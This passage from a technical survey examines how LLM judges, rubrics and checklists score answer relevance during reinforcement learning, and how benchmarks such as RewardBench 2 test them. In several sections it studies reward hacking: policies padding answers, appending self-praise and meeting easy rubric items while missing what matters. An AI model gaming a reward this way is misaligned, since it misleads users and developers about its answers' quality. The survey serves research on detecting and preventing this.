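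At every size, the reasoning judges were more accurate than the judges that answered directly. But when the judges were used to train policies, the direct judges produced the stronger policy in seven of eight matched settings. Their policies' average lead at the peak was 126 Elo points, which on the usual scale means winning about 67% of comparisons. Further training raised one reasoning judge's accuracy from 79.2% to 82.3%, but the policy it then produced was weaker.

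These results don't prove that reasoning is harmful. The two kinds of judge were trained differently, and the 32-billion-parameter judge also answers directly, so it may share the preferences of the judges that do. When Raychev and colleagues had another model compare some of the policies' stories, it chose those from direct-answer training in 42 of 80 cases, close to an even split. The study does show that a judge's accuracy on a fixed test doesn't reliably predict how well it works as a reward. In *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026), the new judge picked better creative writing from sets of eight answers than a judge trained with a form of GRPO, raising the win rate by 7.6 percentage points. That test didn't use the judges to train policies, so it is limited evidence that the new judge would be a better reward.

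### Pairwise judges for open-ended writing

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, trained a policy on Chinese writing tasks using a pairwise judge. The judge writes its own principles for the two texts, critiques both, and scores each from 0 to 10. The training loop has four steps:

1. The policy writes a group of answers to one prompt.
2. The program picks one of them at random as the opponent.
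3. The judge compares the other answers with the opponent. An answer that wins gets +1 and any other gets −1, and this number is its advantage.
4. The program skips the prompt if the verdicts are too one-sided. In a group of 16, it keeps a split of 12 to 4 but not one of 13 to 3.

An opponent from the same group improves along with the policy, so it never becomes too easy to beat. But using a single random opponent adds noise. If the judge slightly prefers A to D, D gets −1 against A and +1 against B, although its relevance is the same.

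The judge correctly predicted human preferences only 57.5% and 54.8% of the time on two sets of writing, compared with 64.7% and 62.8% for a reward model trained on more data. But training with the judge produced a better policy, which scored 3.84 on 211 test prompts, compared with 2.83 for the policy trained with the reward model and 1.23 before training. These scores came from a separate reward model, and Jia and colleagues say its scores agreed well with human judgments. They changed both the reward and the training algorithm, so the judge may not account for all of the improvement.

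When they repeated the comparison with a stronger starting model, people preferred the judge-trained policy on 28 of 166 prompts and the other policy on 18, with 120 ties. That difference could easily be due to chance. The gain over the starting model was clearer, with 47 wins and 13 losses.

### Graders in a laboratory's documentation

OpenAI's *Graders* explains how customers can set up a judge as a reward. The customer supplies a prompt, a grading model and a range of allowed scores. The grading model returns a score and its reasoning steps, and the program clips scores that fall outside the range. The prompt can include a reference answer, but a customer could instead use the relevance instruction above.

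OpenAI recommends a smooth score over pass or fail because the training program can then detect gradual improvement. It also suggests putting examples of great, fair and poor answers in the prompt, and checking that the judge ranks a few answers of known quality in the right order. However, its sample grader allows only scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, so it is less smooth than OpenAI recommends and would produce many ties.

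If the grading model fails to return a number, the answer gets 0, which could matter under GRPO. In a group with scores of 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0, the last answer's advantage is −1.73, even if the 0 came only from the grading model's failure.

OpenAI is closing this service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organizations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access in May 2026, and other customers can't start new training jobs from January 6, 2027. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* lists a similar service for o4-mini and, by invitation, GPT-5. These guides show what a laboratory recommends to customers, which may differ from how it trains its own models.

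### Length

LLM judges tend to favor long answers. In the PrefBERT experiments, GPT-4 gave much higher ratings than people did to the long answers from the policy trained with the reward model. Li and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's bias toward length inflated the score.

NVIDIA's remedy adjusts the reward by comparing lengths within each group. If $\ell_i$ is the length of answer $i$ and $\bar{w}$ the group's average of $w$, then

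$$w_i = 1 - \frac{\ell_i - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}}, \qquad R_i = R_i^{\text{base}} + 0.5\,(w_i - \bar{w})$$

A has 14 words, D has 20 and B has 33. If they form one group, B loses half a point relative to A and D loses 0.16, on a scale where grades mostly run from 1 to 5. This is reasonable here, but the formula would create the same half-point gap between answers of 14 and 15 words if they were the shortest and longest in their group.

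NVIDIA applies a similar adjustment to the length of the policy's reasoning and adds a bonus for the shortest answer if its quality is high enough. Verbosity fell by 30% during training without a loss of accuracy. However, most of the earlier growth in verbosity had been in the reasoning, which the judge never received, so this is only weak evidence that the method removes padding from answers.

### Order

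When Jia and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to create training data for their judge, it gave the first answer the higher score about 60% of the time. They showed it each pair in both orders, and it agreed with the human preference both times for only 500 of 1,000 pairs. After training on those 500 pairs, their own judge tended to favor the second answer. Reinforcement learning on pairs in both orders brought its rate of choosing the first answer close to 50%. Giving less weight to correct verdicts for the position the judge was favoring made that rate steadier from batch to batch.

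The circular comparison also offsets position bias, without requiring extra judgments. Each answer comes first in one comparison and second in the other, so a constant preference for the first position helps all answers equally. Raychev and colleagues instead doubled the number of judgments by having the judge compare every pair in both orders, and they discarded a pair if its two verdicts cancelled out.

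Raychev and colleagues also tried to make their reasoning judges more consistent by doubling the reward for correct verdicts when the judge was usually right in both orders. This had almost no effect, because the bonus applied to every correct verdict in a group and GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which doubled too. *J4R* (2025) changes GRPO to treat the two orders as equivalent starting points.

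### A pleasing style

A policy can also raise its score by praising its own answer. Jia and colleagues noticed that policies trained with reward models often append a long explanation of how well the text meets the user's requirements, even when it doesn't. This could distort relevance grades especially, because the explanation repeats many words from the question and asserts that the answer is relevant.

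On a set of creative writing tasks, these explanations had an average length of 417 after training with the reward model, in answers averaging 1,872. After training with the pairwise judge, they averaged 58, in answers averaging 1,292. They averaged 125 in a model trained only by imitation, with no reward, so the judge seems to have discouraged them and not just failed to reward them.

Judges have stylistic preferences, though. In one experiment by Raychev and colleagues, the policy was rated highly even though 94% of its stories at its peak began with the same line. Responses with no real content can also mislead judges.

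Neither study measured relevance separately, so it is unclear how much a pleasing style would change a grade for relevance alone. The prompt in *JudgeLRM* includes an instruction to avoid bias from style, which is easy to add but may not be enough. Counting statements is probably safer, because a pleasing style would affect the score only if it changed the labels of individual statements.

### The judge's own output

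A judge may prefer text that it wrote or that resembles its own. Chen and colleagues' reward appears especially prone to this bias, since the judge compares each answer with one it has just written. But the bias would make the comparison harder for every answer in the group, and GRPO uses only the differences between their rewards. The main danger is that every answer loses, which would leave no differences in the relevance term.

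The bias is more serious when related models both train and evaluate a policy. In the study by Raychev and colleagues, the judges, the policies and the model that set the standard were all from the Qwen3 family. Shared preferences might explain why direct-answer judges did better by that standard than by the second evaluator's verdicts. But the second evaluator was also a Qwen3 model and had different instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shared preferences. Zhang and colleagues guarded against this bias by training with GLM-4 and testing with GPT-4o and human readers.

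### Disagreement between runs

A judge that writes out its reasoning can reach a different verdict each time it runs. Taking a majority vote over several runs helps only a little. With eight votes instead of one, the accuracy of Jia and colleagues' judge rose from 57.5% to 59.2% on one set of writing and from 54.8% to 57.6% on the other. Training with two votes raised the policy's score from 3.84 to 3.86. Raychev and colleagues also found modest gains from 5 or 16 votes and decided they weren't worth the computation.

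Voting across repeated runs averages out a judge's random errors but not its systematic ones. If the judge picks the worse answer on every run because of its length, a vote over eight runs will pick it too. The same limit applies to *ConsistRM* (2026), which trains a judge on the consistency of its own verdicts, without human labels.

### Guessing what the user wanted

Without a reference, the judge has to infer from the question alone what would count as an answer. This is easy for "Who is Leon Wildes?" but harder for "How can I make a good first impression?", which could be about a job interview, a date or a new neighbor. If the judge interprets the question as being about an interview, it might give C some credit and mark D down, because using someone's name when saying goodbye seems minor compared with preparing for the interview.

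The instruction to accept any reasonable reading helps keep the judge from rejecting D, but it also makes C harder to reject, since a CV often does create an employer's first impression. A stricter instruction, such as limiting the question to meetings in person, would exclude C and still accept D. But someone has to decide that the user meant meetings in person, and the same instruction would be wrong for a user who was applying for a job.

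## Do criteria written for each question make the reward more precise?

A rubric removes some of this guesswork for the judge, because an expert or a language model decides before training what an answer to each question should contain or avoid. Policies trained with rubrics have usually done better than policies trained on grades from a judge without one. But most criteria are met by including something, so a policy can often satisfy more of them just by writing more.

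### From a list to a number

Each criterion $i$ has a weight $w_i$, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault. The judge's verdict $s_i$ is 1 if the criterion holds for the answer and 0 if it doesn't. A common reward is the weighted sum divided by the total of the positive weights, limited to the range from 0 to 1:

$$R(x,y) = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i\, s_i(x,y)}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}\right)$$

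A rubric for the question about first impressions might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends being punctual | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recommends smiling or eye contact | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recommends suitable clothes | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recommends showing interest in the other person | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Includes material that nobody asked for | −4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
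| **Reward** | | **0.8** | **0.2** | **0** | **0.2** | **0** |

The last criterion lowers the score of the padded answer B, which would otherwise be 0.6. But D, which is entirely relevant, scores no higher than B. D would score 0 if the rubric's author hadn't thought to include a criterion for showing interest in people. If these five answers formed a GRPO group, A's advantage would be +1.91 and D's −0.14, so training would make D slightly less likely.

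The penalty is also the same for one digression as for three, so once B has mentioned the Greek carvings, the clock and the melanin don't lower its score any further. B could offset the penalty by adding advice about clothes and about showing interest, and it would then score 0.6 with every digression still in place.

Some rubrics give credit for leaving the material out instead of penalizing its inclusion. Under GRPO, this rewording makes no difference unless the formula clips a score, because the rewording adds the same amount to every answer's score and rescales the total. Clipping raises C's score from −0.4 to 0, the same score as the generic answer E.

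### Rubrics as Rewards

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 20,000 medical questions and another on about 20,000 science questions. Language models used reference answers to write the rubrics, which averaged 7.5 criteria per question. Each criterion was essential, important, optional or a pitfall (an error to avoid). The policy wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini graded them for GRPO.

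The rubrics were used in two ways. Explicit aggregation takes a weighted sum of separate verdicts. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer one grade from 1 to 10. The implicit version did best overall. Compared with a judge that had no rubric, it improved the score by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

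A further experiment on HealthBench questions compared different sources for the criteria. All the rubric results in this table use implicit aggregation.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge alone | 23.9% |
| Judge with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Judge with a rubric written by a model without a reference | 32.0% |
| Judge with a rubric written by people | 34.8% |
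| Judge with a rubric written by a model from a reference | 35.9% |

Most of the gain over the unaided judge came from having a list of criteria, and the reference added another 3.9 points. HealthBench favors rubric training because it scores answers by how many listed criteria they meet. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond, which uses no rubric, may better indicate how much the policies improved in general.

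A reference helps the rubric's author most when the answer must contain particular facts, as it often must in medicine. For first impressions, a reference could do harm, because D would score 0 on a rubric drawn from it, as it does with a verifier.

### Checklists drawn from instructions

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) used a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model to write yes/no criteria for each of 130,000 instructions from real conversations, without reference answers. When asked for the criteria directly, the model tended to restate the instruction, so they first collected answers of varying quality from smaller models and then asked the Qwen model to list the ways an answer could fail.

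The same large model graded answers from 0 to 100 on each criterion, and they averaged 25 grades to reduce noise. When a program could check a criterion, such as the presence of a required word, they averaged its result with the judge's. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with DPO on pairs of its own answers. FollowBench and InFoBench test whether a model meets the requirements in an instruction, and the other two benchmarks compare general quality.

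| Source of the preferences | InFoBench | FollowBench, all requirements met | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Same judge without a checklist | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Skywork reward model | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| Checklist | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

The checklist was the only source of feedback that helped on every benchmark tested, though the reward model was better on the two tests of general quality. Criteria drawn from sample answers also beat those written directly from the instruction, by 75.3 to 72.8 on FollowBench.

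One part of FollowBench comes close to measuring relevance by adding content requirements to open-ended questions. For example, it asks how economic data might affect interest rates, then adds a requirement to consider inflation. The share of answers meeting all such requirements rose from 60.0% to 66.4% with checklists and fell to 52.8% with the Skywork reward model. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that checklists lead the policy to attend to the whole instruction, while other feedback may let it attend to only parts.

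Checklists also introduced a new problem in early experiments, where the policy sometimes wrote a high-level overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. The researchers therefore gave every checklist a maximum-weight criterion that the answer must address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic material. All their main results include this criterion, so its separate effect is unclear.

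### Criteria from the web

One author's list of criteria for an open-ended question will always miss some good ideas. In *QuRL*, Wei, Zong and colleagues (2026) look for more on web pages about the question. Their rubrics cover content and writing quality, and training on them with GRPO raised the benchmark score by 17.0 points.

According to Paper Notes' summary of the *QuRL* study, the method ranks web pages by how often people click on them, condenses the top-ranked ones, and has a language model turn them into criteria. It samples several rubrics for each question and discards those that give different answers similar scores. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 800 questions averaged 59.3, compared with 42.3 after imitation alone. The average was 48.9 without the web material and 47.7 with a reward model in place of the rubrics.

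D would probably score higher here than with a rubric based on a single reference, because popular advice about first impressions often mentions listening. Good but rare advice would still receive little reward, because the ranking favors pages that many people already visit.

### ProxyReward

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *From General to Targeted Rewards*, test a long answer in the way a teacher tests reading comprehension. GPT-4o-mini wrote 9,271 questions in 40 fields, with about 17 true-or-false questions for each. During training, a language model tries to answer these smaller questions using only the policy's text. If $a_j$ is the stored answer to question $j$ and $a'_j$ is the answer that the model gets from the text, the reward, called ProxyReward, is

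$$S(y) = \frac{1}{l}\sum_{j=1}^{l} \mathbb{1}(a'_j = a_j)$$

For the question about first impressions, one item might be "Punctuality helps to make a good impression", with the answer "true". Both A and B support it. D loses the point because it doesn't mention punctuality, although nothing in it is wrong. The formula doesn't penalize extra material, and the model that reads the text couldn't recognize a digression anyway, because it doesn't receive the main question.

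Guo and colleagues trained six small models with DPO and tested them on ProxyQA, a benchmark of human-written questions. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 32.4% to 35.1%, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 25.0% to 30.1%. Training on an unaided judge's grades lowered the scores of all six models, including this Qwen model (to 25.7%) and the Llama model (to 23.4%). That judge had given the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers an average of 99% of the maximum grade, so its grades barely distinguished one answer from another.

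ProxyQA scores answers much as the reward does, so this comparison favors ProxyReward. The researchers also tried a version of the reward based on precision, presumably the share of correct answers among the items the text covers. This version reduced the Qwen model's score to 25.7%, as one would expect if the policy learned to say less and the test counted omissions as errors.

### How much the question-specific part matters

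Gunjal and colleagues found that criteria written for each question did better than one generic list used for every question, because generic items such as "is accurate" and "is concise" miss what the particular question requires. In the summary of QuRL, a fixed checklist scored 44.0 and the full method 59.3. A generic list would, however, save a developer from writing millions of criteria.

*ARES: Automated Rubric Synthesis* (2026), which is unrelated to the ARES classifiers for retrieval systems, reports a much smaller difference. With the same training data and GRPO setup, average benchmark scores were 49.5 for a judge without a rubric, 51.8 with a generic rubric and 52.7 with question-specific rubrics. The largest gain from specific criteria was 9.2 points on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. That gain adds 1.3 points to the average over seven benchmarks, so the generic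 rubric must have scored slightly higher on average across the other six. Specific criteria seem to help most on questions with specific requirements, unlike "How can I make a good first impression?", which has very few.

### What rubrics leave out

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) classified 12,956 criteria from 500 questions. They found that 90.2% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, and only 8.6% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. HealthBench was more balanced, at 76.1% and 22.5%. Irrelevant content is harder to cover with criteria than required facts are, because an answer can go off topic in more ways than anyone can list.

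They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions with an accurate judge and had three stronger models compare its answers before and after. With the rubric in view, these models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions. Without it, they preferred the untrained policy on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
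|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Completeness was the only quality that improved. Answers grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778, so the trade-off between relevance and completeness appears here too. An answer with "some drift or padding" scores 4 on the relevance scale, so part of the fall in relevance may come from answers that were wordy but on topic. The evidence is also correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge, because they didn't retrain with more balanced criteria.

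A less accurate judge makes the reward less precise. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of newly earned credit that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during medical training. With the better judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. In about a fifth of the cases where a judge gave credit wrongly, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required claim. In those cases, the rubric loses much of its precision and rewards closeness of topic, as embeddings do. *MetaRubric* (2026) tests for such errors by deleting the passage that earned a credit, and the judge sometimes still gives the credit. Judges' biases add to these errors, an effect that Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) reproduced in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by planting known biases in a judge.

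### When easy points pay for a missed one

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to the weighted sum. If a correct decision about whether a patient needs emergency care and a reminder to drink water have equal weight, the policy earns the same reward for either, and the reminder is far easier to write. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical rubrics. Its coverage of HealthBench's question-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-agreed criteria, which assess whether the answer gets the decision right for the particular user, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the trained policy wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the referral shouldn't be buried in verbose text.

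This incentive is visible before any training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and scored them again. Naming a listed item without explaining it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Recommending a needless, risky test raised it by 0.3 points, and deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9. Neither effect was larger than that of a paraphrase. Adding correct material that no criterion covered raised the reward by 22.7 points, perhaps because a long addition tends to satisfy some other criterion by accident.

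They went on to change the reward in several ways while keeping the same medical questions:

| Reward | Physicians' criteria | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, response limit halved | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Criteria grouped, all in a group must hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Groups rewritten, with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Groups rewritten, without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
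| One overall grade with the list in view | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but hardly helped, so length alone can't explain the decline. Grouping criteria helps because meeting an easy one earns no credit unless the answer also meets the others in its group. A failure clause cancels the credit for a whole group if, for example, the answer delays urgent care. Every version still scored well below the untrained model on the physicians' criteria, and even the best policy's answers were about three times as long.

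Grouping suits emergency medicine, where every step is necessary, much better than it suits open-ended advice. If the example rubric grouped punctuality with smiling and clothes with showing interest, A's score would fall from 0.8 to 0.6 and D's from 0.2 to 0. If all four were in one group, even A would score 0.

### Penalties and overall grades

Negative criteria are the most obvious remedy, but good ones are hard to write. Gunjal and colleagues scored 37.2% on HealthBench both with and without their pitfall criteria. They suggest that a model writing the rubric can't easily foresee which mistakes the policy will make. In one of their sample rubrics, the pitfall is failing to mention the risks of correcting a patient's blood acidity too fast. Avoiding that pitfall requires more content, so the criterion would not discourage padding. The failure clauses made a difference of only 2.3 points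 in the medical experiment, which is within the variation between training runs, although they did penalize a needless test in the editing experiment.

An overall grade given with the list in view looks more promising for relevance. It matched the rewritten groups in the medical experiment without any rewriting, and Gunjal and colleagues also found it the stronger option. The judge can treat the list as guidance, so it could give D a good grade for advice missing from the list and mark B down for the clock. However, nobody can see how the judge weighed the criteria, and its own preferences can affect the grade more. In science, where the criteria require actual derivations, the overall grade recovered at most 3.2 points of what the weighted sum had lost, compared with 7.5 for the rewritten groups.

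### Revising the rubric during training

*RARE* (2026) points out that fixed criteria can also stop distinguishing between answers as the policy changes. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that a training reward should above all separate very good answers from one another, because training moves toward those answers. A relevance reward, however, should give equally relevant answers, such as A and D, the same score.

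*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a rubric that misses a difference in relevance. The question is how to test for carbon dioxide, and the only criterion is that the answer mentions limewater turning milky. An answer that adds the useful fact that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide gets the same full marks as one that adds the unnecessary detail that the resulting solid dissolves slightly in acid.

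Their method looks for such differences while training is under way:

1. The current policy and an earlier version of it answer the same question.
2. A language model, o3-mini, compares eight pairs of these answers and turns differences that the rubric doesn't cover into new criteria.
3. It removes duplicates, which leaves about eight additions.
4. The judge scores the policy's answers with the extended rubric, and GRPO updates the policy.

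They started from rubrics written by people, with 10 criteria per question on general topics and 18 on science. The revised rubrics improved results by up to 8% over the fixed ones. A short proof explains why more criteria should help. If $g_U$ is the update that the true reward would produce, $g_R$ the one from the rubric, and $w_I$ the weights of the missing criteria, then

$$\lVert g_U - g_R \rVert \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla \log \pi \rVert^2}\;\lVert w_I \rVert_1$$

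The last factor is the total size of the missing weights, so adding a missing criterion lowers the limit on the error. But the list of good advice about first impressions has no obvious end, and the comparison can only find advice that the policy writes. For example, o3-mini can add a criterion for listening, which would raise D's score, only if D or something like it turns up among the samples. Each new criterion for good advice also lets the policy earn another point by writing more.

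*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tries the opposite and leaves out a random part of the rubric at each step so that the policy can't tailor its answers to a fixed list. In the example rubric, B's digressions would then go unpenalized whenever the penalty for them was left out. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training begins.

### Criteria that don't name the content

A criterion can be specific to a question without prescribing the answer. The four items of advice in the example could become one item, "gives at least three usable tips for meeting people", with a weight of 10. If the penalty stays at −4, A and D score 1, B scores 0.6, and C and E score 0, which is the order a relevance reward should produce. The judge now has to decide what counts as a usable tip, so the rubric is somewhat less precise, but it accepts answers that its author didn't foresee.

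Some of the checklists from Viswanathan and colleagues already work like this. For a question about how dyspraxia, a coordination disorder, affects the command of fire crews, one criterion is that the answer covers "multiple ways" it does so, but the criterion doesn't name any. Another is that the answer contains no irrelevant information.

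## How can one test whether a reward measures relevance?

Any of these scores may depend mostly on length, style or completeness, even if a developer calls it a relevance reward. Four kinds of test help to check whether it does.

| Test | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the scores with people's relevance ratings | Whether the reward ranks ordinary answers as people do | Faults that are rare among the rated answers |
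| Have the reward choose among prepared answers | Whether it rejects a particular kind of bad answer | Kinds of bad answer that nobody prepared |
| Change one thing in the answer or the question | What makes the score rise or fall | How often the problem occurs in practice |
| Train a policy on the reward | What the policy learns to exploit | Which part of the reward is at fault |

### How well people agree about relevance

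People agree about relevance much more in some tasks than in others. Two people agreed about 90% of the time in the first Ragas test, where one answer was deliberately incomplete, and on 83% of sub-sentences in the study by Wu and colleagues. But for ordinary answers about natural hazards, the correlation between two people's ratings was only 0.22. People notice clear differences in relevance more consistently than small ones.

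Annotators often disagree about overall quality. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites agreement of about 63% for the preferences in Anthropic-HH. It also analyzes HelpSteer2, where several people rated the same answers from 0 to 4. Their helpfulness ratings differed by at least two points for 43% of answers, and their correctness ratings did for 42%. In MultiPref, a set of repeated comparisons, annotators took opposite sides on overall quality for 46% of pairs, but agreed completely about harmlessness in 87% of cases. Relevance is a narrower question, so judgments of it should depend less on taste, but the analysis doesn't cover relevance and can't confirm this.

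Disagreement between people limits how often even a perfect reward can match their choices. Suppose two people each pick the truly more relevant answer with probability $q$, independently of each other. They agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, so 90% agreement implies that $q$ is about 0.95, and 63% agreement implies about 0.76. A perfect reward would match one person's choices with probability $q$, so a reward that matches them 75% of the time is mediocre if people agree 90% of the time and nearly perfect if they agree 63% of the time.

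For ratings on a scale, averaging over more people raises the limit. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two people's ratings, the correlation between a perfect score and the average of $k$ people's ratings is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}}$$

With $\rho = 0.22$, the limit is 0.47 for one person, 0.60 for two and 0.90 for fifteen. The automated score in the hazard study had a correlation of 0.33, which looks less bad against a limit of 0.60. But with only 50 answers, all of these numbers are very uncertain.

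### LLMBar and its successors

Prepared answers avoid much of this disagreement, because the test's designers make one answer clearly worse. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) built an early test of this kind, LLMBar, in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*. In each of its 419 pairs, one answer follows the instruction and the other doesn't. The researchers curated 100 ordinary pairs by hand. The other 319 are adversarial, meaning that the worse answer is likely to look more attractive:

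- In 134 pairs, the worse answer responds to a similar instruction.
- In 92 pairs, it responds to a related instruction that GPT-4 wrote.
- In 47 pairs, it comes from GPT-4 after a request to be unhelpful.
- In 46 pairs, the researchers devised the trap themselves.

The first two groups test relevance directly, and they also expose length bias. The worse answer averages 712 characters and the better one 287 in the first group, compared with 1,623 and 735 in the second. A reward that favors long answers will often give a higher score to the one that responds to the wrong instruction.

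The first RewardBench included the LLMBar pairs, and later tests built on RewardBench. RM-Bench varies the style and length of the answers, and ReWordBench makes superficial changes such as typos and paraphrases.

### One good answer among four

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) adapted the LLMBar method for a new benchmark, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. The benchmark has 1,865 questions in six sets: factuality, precise instructions, math, safety, Focus and Ties. About 70% of the questions came from real chatbot users and hadn't appeared in earlier benchmarks.

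In every set except Ties, the reward model scores four answers and succeeds only if it scores the one good answer highest. Random guessing succeeds 25% of the time. This is harder than choosing between two answers, because a model that prefers the good answer to each bad one 90% of the time would score it highest only 73% of the time if its mistakes were independent.

Focus is the set closest to relevance. Its 495 questions test whether a reward model detects good, on-topic answers to general requests. The construction has three steps:

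1. A language model answers the user's question in the normal way. This is the good answer.
2. A language model rewrites the question so that it asks for something slightly different.
3. Language models answer the rewritten versions, and three of these answers become the bad answers to the original question.

One user asked for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. The good answer gives arguments on each side. The three bad answers discuss the effect on international relations, the environmental damage, and changes in American public opinion. All three are about the bombings, so one of them could easily get the highest score if the score is based on closeness of topic.

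The study's summary table lists this method as "system prompt variation", but the fuller description refers to rewritten user questions. System prompts, which are standing instructions a model receives before the user's question, have a clearer role in the factuality set, where some instruct the model to make subtle errors.

The Focus labels are based on how the models produced the answers, not on separate human judgments of relevance. Malik and colleagues checked the method by hand, but not every item. If the rewriting model changed the question about first impressions to "How can I make a good first impression at work?", the resulting answer could be almost as relevant to the original question as the one labelled good. The answer labelled good could also digress. Such errors are probably uncommon, since some reward models agree with nearly all the labels, but a model could also have learned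 to recognize some other trace that the method left in the answers.

Focus also covers only some kinds of irrelevance. Its bad answers resemble C, the advice about CVs, so a model could do very well on Focus and still reward the padding in B. Lu and colleagues found that ordinary reward models often miss slight drift.

### Questions with several correct answers

The 102 questions in Ties have more than one correct answer. An example is "Name a color of the rainbow", with seven. Malik and colleagues wrote the questions and answers by hand with some help from AI models. If $c_{\max}$ and $c_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest scores among the correct answers, and $w_{\max}$ is the highest among the wrong ones, the natural reading of the scoring rule is that it combines two conditions:

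$$c_{\min} > w_{\max} \qquad \text{and} \qquad c_{\min} - w_{\max} > c_{\max} - c_{\min}$$

The first condition requires every correct answer to score higher than every wrong one. The second requires the gap between the lowest correct score and the highest wrong score to be larger than the spread among the correct answers. Suppose the correct answers "red" and "green" score 5.0 and 4.6, and the wrong answer "pink" scores 3.0. The gap is 1.6 and the spread is 0.4, so both conditions hold. If "green" scored 3.8, the first condition would still hold, but the second would fail because the gap would be 0.8 and the spread 1.2. Training on such a reward would push the policy toward "red" more strongly than away from "pink".

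A relevance reward must have the same property to score A and D fairly. But Ties measures it on questions with short answers and definite facts. "Pink" is a relevant but wrong answer to the rainbow question, so the first condition tests correctness. The good answers to such questions never differ from each other as much as A and D do.

### Scores on Focus and Ties

When RewardBench 2 first appeared, leading models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the first RewardBench. QRM-Gemma-2-27B, one of the stronger reward models available at the time, averages 76.7. The highest average in the ICLR version is 84.1. The comparison by Wang and colleagues from September 2026 includes nothing higher, but the table shows only a selection.

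| Model | Type | Average | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 (Llama, 8B) | Reward model | 84.1 | 98.4 | 81.2 |
| LMUnit (Llama, 70B) | Judge | 80.5 | 97.0 | 90.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judge | 79.5 | 80.5 | 81.1 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | Reward model | 76.7 | 95.4 | 83.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Judge | 76.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 |
| Skywork V2 (Llama, 3B) | Reward model | 74.7 | 96.0 | 67.7 |

The Focus part of *RewardBench 2* can still expose a poor reward model, but it can't separate the best ones. A score of 98.4 means about eight mistakes in 495 questions, and eight of the 21 models that Malik and colleagues list score at least 96. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* entry in a database of benchmark results covers 188 systems and lists the benchmark as not yet saturated, which is true of the average score but hardly of Focus.

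Ties is harder for small models than Focus. The 3-billion-parameter version of Skywork V2 scores only 2.4 points lower than the 8-billion version on Focus, but 13.5 points lower on Ties. Recognizing an answer to the wrong question, which Focus tests, seems to be easier than what Ties tests.

The two general-purpose judges score lower on Focus than a reward model with 3 billion parameters. This may be because judges often give several answers the same grade, and a tie for first place earns only part of a point. Malik and colleagues also had the judges pick the best of the four answers directly and reported whichever method worked better, so ties may not explain the whole gap. Both judges date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

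Training data affects Focus scores more than model size does. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Tulu model on two preference datasets. The model trained on the Tulu data scored 71.3 on Focus, and the one trained on the Skywork data scored 93.7. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on the Tulu data scored 63.2. A low Focus score may therefore be fairly easy to fix with different training pairs, but a high score may partly reflect training on pairs similar to those in the test.

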